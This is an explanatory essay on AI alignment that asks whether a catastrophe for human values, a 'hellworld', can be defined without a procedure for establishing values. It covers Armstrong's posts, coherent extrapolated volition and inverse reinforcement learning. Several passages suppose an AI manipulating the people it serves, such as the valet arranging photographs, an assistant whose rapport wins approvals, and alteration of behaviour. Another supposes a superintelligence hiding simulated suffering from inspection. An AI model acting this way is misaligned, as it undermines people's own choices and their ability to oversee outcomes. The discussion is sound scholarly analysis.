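# Can a catastrophe for human values be defined without first saying how those values are established?

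## What it means for a world to violate human values

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want them to, a hellworld is a world of very low value by human values, whether or not it looks bad. The word comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019), a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Armstrong asked whether a world could be terrible in a way that nobody could describe to humans, or even summarise for them. He claimed that the idea of a hellworld makes no sense without some procedure for establishing what human values are, and that a violation of those values which nobody could summarise seems almost impossible by definition. In reply to a reader, he asked more pointedly whether a world people end up in is automatically not a hellworld if no honest AI can describe to them how it might be one. Other writers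 on alignment kept returning to the problem, and the posts that link to Armstrong's run from February 2019 to October 2023.

A powerful AI changes many things as it works, most of which nobody minds. If its makers tell it to avoid catastrophe, either they or the AI must know which changes would be catastrophic.

Armstrong had run into this difficulty a year before, in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). Corrigibility is roughly the property of being helpful to a user while keeping the user in control. His example is a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The valet can influence the will just by choosing which photographs go on top. Such tricks are easy enough to list and forbid, but an AI that could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation wouldn't need them. Armstrong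 therefore concluded that the AI has to be judged by the outcome, by comparing what the person has come to do, believe and value with some idealised version of what that should have been. He allowed that the AI might not need to reach the single best outcome and could aim for anywhere within an acceptable range. A definition of catastrophe would set the lower limit of that range.

It is unclear how hard it would be to define a catastrophe for human values. Armstrong's *A theory of human values* (2019) sketches a way of combining one person's conflicting preferences and looks for a guarantee that the result won't be terrible. He admits that the guarantee is hard to give because "terrible outcomes" has no definition, and a full definition could itself serve as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is). If there were a simpler definition, people could rule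 out the worst futures first and argue about the rest later.

Some approaches to AI safety put less weight on outcomes. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, much of the expected safety comes from AIs that reject options for rogue behaviour, without directly caring about the same long-term outcomes as people do. Such an AI might not need a definition of catastrophe, though the people who choose among its plans would still find one useful.

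### Worlds, scores and thresholds

A world here means a complete history, past and future, including whatever the minds in it experience. The definition covers the whole history because it can matter how people came to be as they are. It also covers more than an observer sees. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, notes that researchers generally define rewards over observations and utilities over states of the world. The distinction matters here because two worlds can look identical to every observer while one of them contains a computer full of suffering minds that nobody ever inspects.

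A value procedure is any rule that uses facts about people to score or rank possible worlds. The facts might be what people choose, what they say, what they feel or what they would want if they knew more. A global vote on possible futures would be a crude example. Much of the technical literature doesn't state which procedure it uses. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and use "preferences" instead.

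Write V_P(w) for the score that procedure P gives to world w, and t_P for the threshold that goes with P. Then w is a violation of human values under P when

V_P(w) < t_P.

The threshold has the subscript because the numbers on a scale are partly arbitrary. Doubling every score and adding ten leaves the ranking of worlds unchanged, but the threshold t must become 2t + 10 to pick out the same worlds. Some procedures return only a ranking. For these, a benchmark world can replace the threshold, and w is a violation if P ranks it below the benchmark.

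How bad a world must be to count as a violation is a separate choice from the procedure for establishing values. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Armstrong's post, considered a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where people are superficially happy and individuality has gone. He found it unappealing, but it struck him as a world of low positive value, while "hellworld" suggested to him a world of negative value. Someone could rank worlds exactly as he does and still set a higher threshold, so that a future counts as a violation when it falls far short of what it might have been. The zero point also has to be chosen. Some of the methods in *A theory of human values* for combining preferences require a "natural zero", which Armstrong takes from a person's picture of the status quo. A world slightly worse than today's has a negative score if the present is zero, but may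 score well above zero if an empty universe is.

A single score is a simplification. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley takes impossibility theorems from ethics as a reason not to give an artificial general intelligence a utility function at all. These theorems arise when several objectives matter at once and none reduces to another. Armstrong makes the milder point that a utility function puts all outcomes in one complete order, which people's preferences need not do. If a procedure doesn't rank a world against the benchmark, it doesn't determine whether that world violates human values.

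There is also more than one procedure for establishing human values. Armstrong describes these values as contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. Someone can firmly want both to enjoy food and to be thin. An opinion can depend on whether a question speaks of saving people or of people dying, and new technologies keep raising questions that old values don't answer. Values also change under social pressure or with a new role in life, often without the person noticing, and a skilled human or AI can exploit this. Different procedures will handle these problems differently. One might weigh the love of food against the wish to be thin by how strongly the person feels each, while another might ask which wish the person would rather be without. A procedure is admissible here if it counts as a reasonable reading of what human values are. Which procedures qualify is disputed, but on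 most accounts more than one will.

### Three senses of independence

The question of whether anyone can define a violation "independently of the procedure" can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

- A definition is independent in wording if it mentions no value procedure.
- A verdict on a world w is independent if every admissible procedure returns the same one: either V_P(w) < t_P for all of them, or for none.
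- A definition is independent in use if someone can apply it to a world without running any value procedure.

*AGI Ruin*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, would settle for a powerful AI that carries out some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard for success can be turned into a rule that a world violates human values if an AI kills more than a billion people in it. The rule doesn't mention any procedure for establishing those values, and applying it only requires counting deaths, so it is independent of such procedures in both wording and use.

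Under the rule, a world in which an AI painlessly kills every human being in their sleep one night is plainly a violation. But two admissible procedures could rank that world at opposite extremes, even though it is clear how many people died. One could score a world by how little human suffering there is from now on, on the view that people fundamentally care about avoiding suffering. There is no human suffering after that night, so no possible future scores higher. The other could rank the same world at the very bottom, on the view that people care about there being human lives.

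Another definition, "A world is a violation if it is a disaster for humanity," also mentions no procedure for establishing values. But nobody could apply it to the same sleeping population without first deciding what a disaster for humanity is, which is what a value procedure determines. So a definition can leave the procedure out of its wording and still depend on one when it is applied.

A definition can also mention procedures and yet be applied without running any. One example is "a world is a violation if every admissible procedure scores it below its threshold". Suppose the procedure based on suffering turned out not to be admissible, and someone then proved that all the remaining ones score any world with a billion killings below their thresholds. Counting the killings would then be enough to show that the world of the sleepers is a violation.

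### Five test worlds

Five imaginary worlds put different kinds of strain on these ideas. The first is the one just described.

| World | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Painless extinction | Every human being dies at once, without pain or warning, and no people come after them. |
| Hidden torture | Life looks pleasant to everyone who can see it, while computers run vast numbers of simulated people in torment. |
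| Contented conditioning | As in *Brave New World*, a society conditions its members from birth to enjoy shallow pleasures and to want nothing else. |
| Disputed alteration | Someone changes every human mind in a way that half of humanity beforehand finds necessary and the other half finds repugnant. |
| The unfamiliar world | People today would find life there repellent, but would endorse it after long reflection. |

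Painless extinction is hard to define as a violation of human values because nobody suffers and nobody is left to be disappointed. A definition therefore has to state what the loss consists of, which might be the thwarted wishes of the people who died or the lives that will never happen. Extinction is still easy to explain, since anyone alive the day before would understand the sentence "everyone dies tonight".

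Armstrong's own example of a hellworld contains hidden torture. It is easy to see why such a world has low value, but it may be hard to explain to anyone what is wrong with it. He wrote that its surface could look "irresistibly positive", and an AI trying to make such a world could presumably make the hellish parts too complex for anyone to describe. Sotala had suggested that worlds which make their own inhabitants suffer are relatively straightforward to detect by checking for immense amounts of suffering, given a reasonable definition of it. Armstrong answered that this check might be impossible if a superintelligence had hidden the suffering. Sotala granted this, but said that looking for suffering still seemed easier than working out all of human values and then checking a world against them.

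The contented conditioning case comes from the same exchange. Sotala distinguished worlds that violate the values of their own inhabitants from worlds that violate the values of outside observers, and the conditioned society is of the second kind. He added that creating such a society might involve a great deal of suffering if unwilling people were forced to adapt, so the case here assumes that everyone was born into it. A definition then has to specify whose values the procedure uses, as well as how high to set the threshold. What is wrong with this society is easy to explain to Huxley's readers but harder to explain to its inhabitants, because conditioning has removed the wishes that an explanation would appeal to.

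Disputed alteration is almost purely a problem of definition. Each half of humanity can state its view plainly, and the other half can understand it. The two halves lack a common verdict, because a procedure for establishing human values can favor either one, depending on how it weighs them. Timing also matters, because if the alteration leaves everyone pleased to have undergone it, measuring people's values afterwards will show no dispute.

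The unfamiliar world is difficult both to judge by a definition and to explain to people. The idea of such a world is an old one in writing about the far future. *Eutopia is Scary* holds that a successful future would shock people of the twenty-first century if they arrived without slow adaptation, and that it would discomfort them because it is better. *Building Weirdtopia* observes that utopias and dystopias both confirm the reader's existing moral sensibilities, and proposes a third kind of imagined society, the weirdtopia. A procedure that uses people's current values would give the opposite verdict on the unfamiliar world from one that uses the values they would hold after reflection. An honest adviser could list everything repellent about the place in an afternoon, but might need years to convey the considerations in its favour. Armstrong asked one sceptical reader to imagine sitting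 through a ten-year lecture without any change in values. Someone who approved of the unfamiliar world after such a lecture might have finally understood it, or the lecture might simply have changed their values.

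## Three kinds of procedure for establishing human values

Human values are underdefined and changeable, so Armstrong thought that anyone who wants to say what they are has to extract the key values that don't vary (invariants), combine the contradictory ones into a consistent whole (a synthesis), or work out what people would want under better conditions (an extrapolation). His post on hellworlds covers all three procedures in one sentence, but they can lead to quite different verdicts on the same world.

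### Invariants

The obvious way to find an invariant is to put the same choice to someone again and again, in different moods, wordings and circumstances, and to keep only the preferences that never flip. Write w >_c v when the person prefers world w to world v under condition c, and let C be the set of conditions tried. The invariant ranking then puts w above v only if

w >_c v for every c in C.

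For the invariants of a group, the same has to hold for every member as well.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics produce circular preferences like these, because each pairing brings a different quality of the food to mind. The person's choice of topping depends on what else is on offer, so the procedure discards their ranking of toppings. It keeps their preference for any of the three over a poisoned pizza, because they would make that choice however the question came up.

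The procedure also discards much weightier opinions. Armstrong told a reader that in many areas, people have no settled values until someone presents them with a problem. They then form values that often depend on how the problem is phrased, and stick to them. His example is Soviet and American journalists visiting each other's countries. A person may hold such an opinion for life and make sacrifices for it, but it isn't an invariant if a different wording would have produced the opposite opinion.

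Someone also has to choose the set C. If it covers only one quiet afternoon, nearly everything a person wants will count as stable, but if it includes an upbringing like the one in *Brave New World*, little may count as stable besides a dislike of pain. The formula doesn't determine C, and adding "under all normal circumstances" doesn't either, because someone must still decide what counts as normal.

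The main objection is that the surviving list will be too short. Yudkowsky (2004) raises it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* against people who would give an AI four great moral principles or ten commandments. He represents human values as a sum of utility functions, while granting that human psychology doesn't really work that way. He argues that even if ten of the hundreds of human drives reached the AI intact, it would completely disregard the rest, and might keep people from harm at the expense of their liberty. A list of invariants has better evidence behind it than a list of principles picked by a philosopher, but it can leave out just as much.

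A defender of invariants can reply that a threshold for catastrophe doesn't have to specify as much as a goal does. An AI that maximises ten values will sacrifice an eleventh whenever that helps, whereas an AI that only has to avoid worlds that badly violate the ten leaves people to decide the rest. This is a good answer to the worry about maximising, but it doesn't protect values that are missing from the list. If the wish for liberty turns out to vary with mood and upbringing, it would be left off, and a world of well-fed prisoners would not count as a catastrophe.

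### Synthesis

Synthesis keeps the preferences that don't survive as invariants, including contradictory ones, and combines them into one ranking. In June 2019, Armstrong drew up a detailed plan for doing this, which starts from one person at one moment and ends with a utility function. He admitted that human preferences are very far from being utility functions, but he expected them to become fixed before long, and thought it better to build something stable than to let an unstable mix of preferences change until it settled.

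Armstrong starts from partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations within a person's mental model of the world that differ in one respect, with everything else held constant, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". He looks for these preferences in mental models because behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person values. He acknowledges that this is a choice, since nothing in the universe compels anyone to count these particular features of the brain as the person's preferences.

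At any given moment a person has only a few partial preferences in mind, so someone has to draw out the rest by asking, and a question can create the preference it was supposed to reveal. Armstrong therefore allows only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that leave the person's state of mind much as it was. He would allow "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not an hour of scene-setting. He is equally wary of preferences like "if I hear a convincing argument that X is good, I want to prefer X", because a clever enough speaker could use one to instill almost any other preference. He accepts such a preference only where a short stream of information is enough to meet its condition.

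Armstrong then weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it, and lowers the weight in extreme situations, because the usual links between concepts may have broken down. If plants turned out to be conscious, for example, it would be unclear whether they still counted as plants in the sense that people's preferences about plants assume. Ambiguous extreme situations also get a slight negative score, which other considerations can outweigh.

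The preferences still cover only the narrow cases in which people hold them, so the next step is to group similar ones and extend them to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become an aversion to pain, violence and theft anywhere. Some concepts are hard to extend. "Natural", as a word for products, stops making sense in strange enough surroundings, though its usual associations of healthy, traditional and non-polluting extend better. Armstrong thought that standard machine learning should be able to do much of this. One reader doubted it, writing that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do that yet, and assigned the problem to an earlier stage of the plan, which fixes what the symbols in a person's head refer to. Whichever stage handles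 it, a synthesis that hasn't solved this problem can't score the world of hidden torture, because it can't detect that there are any victims.

After that the arithmetic is simple. If u_i(w) is how well world w does by the i-th extended preference, k_i is the weight of that preference, and a_i is a correction explained below, the synthesis gives w the score

U(w) = a₁k₁u₁(w) + a₂k₂u₂(w) + … + a_nk_nu_n(w).

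Armstrong expects contradictory preferences to cause fewer problems here than one might fear, because directly opposed preferences are rare and a weighted sum tends to produce a compromise. He gives the example of an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

The corrections a_i come from meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences. For example, wanting to be more generous increases the weight of a person's generous impulses and reduces that of their mean ones. Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, which prevents loops. A higher one doesn't automatically override a lower one, so a vague desire to live by some formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. People can also have preferences about the synthesis itself, such as that simple preferences should count for more. Armstrong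 did not solve the case of preferences about the synthesis that refer to themselves. The difficult one in practice is people's common tendency to reject any set of values that someone else has worked out for them.

Armstrong's procedure corrects a person's factual mistakes but not their vices. A preference that rests on the belief that trees can think becomes a preference about what to do if they could, but a bigot's synthesis will be bigoted unless the bigot also wishes to be otherwise. Combining different people's preferences is a further step. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers the obvious method, which is to weight each person's utilities by some measure of intensity and add them up. One difficulty is that many people have preferences about how others behave, including which religious or cultural beliefs they hold. Armstrong has suggested removing anti-altruistic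 preferences before adding. That would deal with sadistic preferences, but it is less clear how it would treat a sincere wish to save a neighbour's soul.

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no formal representation of human values can, by itself, keep an AI aligned as it grows more capable and meets new situations. As part of the argument, Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so any weighting settles real conflicts between them arbitrarily. On this view, meta-preferences don't help, because they are values too and conflict in the same way. Armstrong would concede much of this. He says that he is constructing a utility function rather than discovering one, that the construction involves arbitrary choices, and that he hopes every reasonable way of making them will avoid disasters.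 Spizzirri also points out that a system which acts must settle on one policy, even if the conflicts between values remain unresolved. But judging whether a world falls below a threshold doesn't require deciding how much equality a unit of liberty is worth if the world is terrible on both counts.

The other part of the argument is harder to answer. Spizzirri claims that any fixed encoding of values will misfit the situations that an advanced AI creates by operating, because the concepts in the encoding change their meaning. Suppose an assistant is trained to get users' consent before doing anything consequential, and consent at that time means explicit approval. The assistant then becomes part of people's lives and builds rapport with them, and they approve things that they would never have approved otherwise. Explicit approval is now different from unmanipulated choice, and the encoding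 can't distinguish them because its writers didn't need to. Spizzirri argues that retraining on fresh data doesn't solve the problem, since the new data still use the old vocabulary and will misfit again after the next shift.

Armstrong's later work is a possible reply. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he discusses how an AI might extend its concepts to cases its training never covered, which he sees as the very centre of AI alignment. Some extensions are trivial: a car painted a slightly different colour is still a car. But he grants that when the way one describes the world changes drastically, it can be really unclear what to do. The reply therefore works for some new situations but fails for others, including some of the strangest futures, which a definition of catastrophe most needs to cover. Spizzirri thinks there is a limit to what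 specified values can achieve, though he doesn't call them useless. He would rather have AI systems develop values through interaction, somewhat as children do. He admits that such values might diverge from human ones in ways that are hard to detect. Anyone checking for this divergence would need some account of human values to check against.

### Extrapolation

People don't always ask for what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred can be said to want box B. An extrapolation is any method for getting from what is known about Fred to his volition. This step is hardly noticeable with two boxes, but it is very large if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is how to write the code for an AI.

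Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to the whole of humanity, under four idealising conditions. The first is that people know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. The second is that they think faster, which Yudkowsky extends to thinking better. The third is that they are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The fourth is that people have grown up farther together, because someone who had done all their thinking alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what humans want. Two further clauses apply the method to itself, so that people's own wishes determine which of their desires should count and whether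 the method should be replaced.

Yudkowsky lists three ways in which an extrapolation can go soft:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when it is a matter of chance what Fred would come to want.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred will complain if he gets a banana and complain if he doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At short distance he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, while at long distance he would find it blankly incomprehensible.

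The word "coherent" adds a requirement of agreement. Coherence rises as more people want the same thing and want it more strongly, and it falls when others clearly oppose it. A strong, clear preference of ten per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a minor, muddled preference of sixty per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted it to take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there were an eighty per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. He didn't think this a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. That asymmetry suits a definition of catastrophe, which only has to rule worlds out. Yudkowsky was less sure of the asymmetry, and before he finished the paper he had moved these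 rules on agreement from the starting design to something that people might adopt later.

Where wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for humanity to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". The later article on Arbital handles divergence similarly. Extrapolated people might all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, in which case the AI should prevent the paperclips and not intervene over the toppings. If a method found no agreement even on the paperclips, that would be a sign, according to the article, that someone had chosen a silly way to extrapolate. This is sensible engineering advice, but it means that people are testing the procedure against a judgment about catastrophe that they made before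 running it.

Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious fear about CEV, that a majority could use it to harm a minority. If only a fifth of humanity is nice, or would become so under extrapolation, the rest might favour a rule that anyone may do as they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would pass because they would lose nothing by it. They might also rewrite the procedure to leave the minority out. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

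Yudkowsky replied that strong feeling counts for more than numbers, so a few people who care intensely about animals could protect them from a majority that is merely indifferent. That helps only if the majority doesn't care much. In Arbital's version of the worry, ninety per cent of people would get so much out of being god-emperors over artificial slaves that no minority could outweigh them. Another of his replies is that the programmers have no better source of values to appeal to. A right that holds regardless of what anyone thinks of it is recorded only in the minds of people who believe in it, and if the programmers wrote in a bill of rights, they would in effect be taking over the world. Yudkowsky was willing to allow a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only answer yes or no. But a judge from the present may reject good futures along with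 bad ones, just as an American of 1800 with a veto over the year 2000 might have used it on seeing interracial marriage.

Arbital proposes a more elaborate check. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition, then separately extrapolates the volition of the project's contributors to decide a single vote for or against the result. If the vote is against, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated volition then decides a second vote, and if that is also against, the AI shuts down. Each vote is on whether the outcome is too horrible to allow, not on whether the contributors would prefer something else. The scheme therefore needs a threshold for catastrophe, which it gets by running a second value procedure on a smaller group. It protects a minority if the contributors belong to it or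 share its wishes, but other minorities depend on the contributors' sympathy.

Small groups can also harm large ones. One suggestion for combining people's wishes was a parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had devised for weighing rival ethical theories. Delegates bargain, and if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting what is wrong with this. Suppose one person in a hundred sincerely wants to create Hell for everybody else, and Hell is a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. Give a good future the value +1, an empty one 0 and Hell −100, and assume that the other ninety-nine would each use the dictatorship to make a future that is good for all of them. For an ordinary person, the prospect if talks break down is then

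0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than nothing, so ordinary people would do better to hand over the entire future in exchange for a promise of no Hell, and the one per cent can demand that. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to avoid bargaining from a random dictatorship. A different starting point for the bargaining would remove the problem in this form. But nobody in the example is ignorant or confused, so more knowledge and reflection would not have helped. The rule for combining people's wishes causes all the damage, and any method that covers more than one person must have such a rule.

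### How the procedures could score the five worlds

The scores in the following table are invented to show how the five test worlds could score under three admissible procedures that start from the values of people alive today. The threshold is −50 in every column, and worlds below it are in bold.

| World | Invariants | Synthesis | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | **−90** | **−80** | **−70** |
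| Hidden torture | **−100** | **−95** | **−95** |
| Contented conditioning | **−60** | −20 | −30 |
| Disputed alteration | 0 | −40 | **−60** |
| The unfamiliar world | **−65** | −30 | **+60** (above the threshold) |

The single positive score is also in bold. Scores in different columns are comparable only by which side of the threshold they fall on, because a −60 from one procedure may not mean the same as a −60 from another.

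Hidden torture gets almost the same score under every procedure. An aversion to torment is present in every mood, carries heavy weight and isn't something people reason themselves out of. These scores depend on each procedure counting the simulated victims as people who suffer. The scores for extinction vary a little more. The wish to go on living is among the most stable wishes people have, but a synthesis also includes their wish for suffering to end, which painless extinction satisfies, and long reflection might lead a few people to favour extinction for that reason.

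The conditioned society falls below the threshold only under invariants. Suppose people steadily object to having someone else choose their desires for them, while the pleasures they want change from day to day. The procedure keeps the objection and discards the pleasures, so there is nothing to set against it. A synthesis counts both. Suppose it contains three preferences, with weights that add up to one. The society scores +80 on freedom from suffering (weight 0.3), −80 on individuality (0.4) and −40 on personal growth (0.3). The total is

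0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × (−80) + 0.3 × (−40) = −20.

Adding the meta-preference "I would rather be free than comfortable" doubles the weight of individuality and halves the weight of freedom from suffering. Dividing by the new total weight of 1.25 gives a score of −51.2, so the society now counts as a violation. The society itself hasn't changed, and neither has anyone's opinion of comfort or individuality considered separately. Extrapolation gives a score of −30, assuming well-informed people would still disagree about how much contentment is worth to those who never had the chance to refuse it.

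The order reverses for the disputed alteration. Half of humanity thinks it necessary and half finds it repugnant, so the invariant score is zero, but only because no shared value bears on it. The synthesis score is −40 if those who feel repugnance feel it more strongly than the others feel the need. Extrapolation could score lower still, at −60, because under Yudkowsky's design humanity should keep its options open where wishes diverge, and changing every human mind closes them. The −60 also depends on counting objections for more than approvals, which is one of the rules that Yudkowsky removed from the starting design and left for people to adopt later if they wished. Without that rule, the score might well be higher.

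The procedures differ most on the unfamiliar world. People today find it repellent in any mood and however it is described, and a procedure based on invariants counts only stable reactions like this. A synthesis gives the same repulsion much less weight, because Armstrong discounts preferences about situations far from ordinary life, and a wish to be open-minded might reduce that weight further. Extrapolation gives +60 because people would endorse this world after long reflection. But Armstrong warns that people who think for a very long time may simply drift, or wander at random until they settle somewhere, and an endorsement reached that way would be poor evidence that the world is good.

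## Does the idea of a terrible world depend on a procedure?

It is one thing to say that different procedures give different verdicts on some worlds, and another to say that without a procedure the word "hellworld" means nothing. Armstrong argued for the stronger claim in only a few sentences, which come to the following:

1. A hellworld is a world that goes against our values.
2. Our values are underdefined and changeable.
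3. Only a procedure for establishing our values can make them definite enough for anyone to say what they are.
4. So without a procedure, the idea of a hellworld is empty.

The opening premise is close to a definition, but "our values" could mean what people value or what is actually valuable. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, note that "human values" is a flexible expression whose meaning is often left intuitive. Armstrong clearly means what people value, since he says that our values derive from us and don't float in space. On that reading, the premise holds, and anyone who thinks a world can be terrible regardless of what people value is talking about something else.

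There is good evidence that human values are underdefined and changeable. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a study in which people assessed their own values differently when the questions came in a different order. But this doesn't show that people are undecided about torture. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, yet a man with no hair is certainly bald. To conclude that the idea of a hellworld is empty, Armstrong needs human values to be underdefined everywhere, even about the worst outcomes, but the evidence shows only that they are underdefined in places.

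The premise that only a procedure can make values definite has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a procedure is any rule that leads from facts about people to scores for worlds. If what people value depends on facts about them, such a rule exists even if nobody has written it down, so the premise is true but gives no guidance about what to do. On the strong reading, somebody has to choose the rule because the facts about people don't single one out, so which worlds are terrible is partly a matter of choice.

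Even the strong reading wouldn't make the idea of a hellworld meaningless. Armstrong himself says that without a single agreed way of formalising our values, an AI could still list the plausible formalisations under which a world is a hellworld and those under which it isn't. The word would then have a meaning under each formalisation.

### What behaviour leaves open

The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is the best support for the strong reading. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do.

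Suppose an AI has finished watching someone and can predict perfectly what she would do in any situation. The complete list of these actions is her policy, π. The AI is looking for her reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she values it. It also needs her planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her reasoning, good and bad, including every bias. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if

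p(R) = π.

Any reward function, however absurd, can pass this test if the AI pairs it with a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The AI therefore can't rule out any reward function from her behaviour alone, and a wrong guess can lead to high regret, which is the value a policy misses compared with the best policy available. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function it can't exclude.

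When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann try this with pairs of planners and reward functions, measuring a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This doesn't help, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward function that is zero everywhere, so that the person wants nothing and happens to behave as she does. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so that she never makes a mistake. A realistic pair would need far more information, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that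 the realistic pair is more complex, though they give several arguments for it.

The most troubling pair is the realistic one turned upside down. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A person who wants something and pursues it with ordinary human competence behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and gets it backwards every time. A program that models the second person is longer than one that models the first by only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell them apart either.

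Suppose Ruth has two buttons. One creates a garden world where everyone flourishes, and the other creates the world of hidden torture, which someone has described to her in full. She presses the button for the garden.

| Reading of Ruth | Garden | Hidden torture | How she chooses | Button she presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1 | −1 | Takes the higher score | Garden |
| Reversed | −1 | +1 | Takes the lower score | Garden |

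If the threshold for a violation is −0.5, the torture violates Ruth's values on the ordinary reading and the garden violates them on the reversed one. The reversed reading swaps the best and worst worlds, but her behaviour fits both readings perfectly. An AI that adopted the reversed reading would create the torture to satisfy what it took to be her values. Her protests couldn't correct it, because they are also part of her policy and the reversed pair predicts them too.

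Two opposite accounts of what someone wants can both be plausible if they explain only one decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and judge from the probabilities that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and judge from his confidence that he does have them. These aims are exact opposites in this hand, but calling makes sense for either. Someone who could look inside Alice's head might see whether she was relying on the probabilities or on Bob's manner, but they would first have to work out which parts of her thinking represented the cards. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help too, though people who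 interpret such behaviour already make many assumptions about one another.

Huxley's society of contented, conditioned citizens raises a similar problem. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that overrides someone's behaviour, by manipulation or even brain surgery, so that the person acts exactly as if pursuing a new goal. The person may still be rational and value the new goal in these circumstances, or their values may be unchanged and their behaviour may no longer serve them. Both accounts predict the same actions, but the person has lost something only on the second. Anyone who is sure that Huxley's citizens have lost something has already chosen between the two accounts on some basis other than the citizens' behaviour.

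Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. Yet people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

Some of these assumptions are much more open to dispute than others. Rejecting the reversed reading of Ruth only requires assuming that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, which any admissible procedure would include. But in one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.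 The result is therefore good evidence that the finer questions about human values have no answers until somebody chooses a rule. It is much weaker evidence that the badness of torture depends on such a choice, because hardly anyone would give up the assumption needed there.

### If badness is there to be discovered

Moral realists hold that the basic moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For them, a world full of torment is terrible whether or not people object to it, and a procedure can at most help people discover this. Dale and Saad list whatever values the true moral theory endorses as one possible target for aligning AI. If there is such a theory, it would determine which worlds are terrible before anyone had a procedure for finding out.

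Armstrong could answer that this is a different idea of a terrible world. Suppose the true moral theory gives animals and digital minds the same standing as people, but almost everyone disagrees. A world in which humanity prospers at the expense of animals and digital minds would be morally terrible but would suit human values very well. A realist can reasonably care more about the moral catastrophe, but it isn't a catastrophe for human values in Armstrong's sense.

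Realists may also be unable to tell which worlds are the terrible ones. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that the origins of people's values undermine the justification for those values. They give the analogy of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by luck, but the person no longer has grounds for holding it. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection largely shaped human values, and that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped anyone reproduce. If moral truths are independent of people's attitudes, human values are therefore very unlikely to match them.

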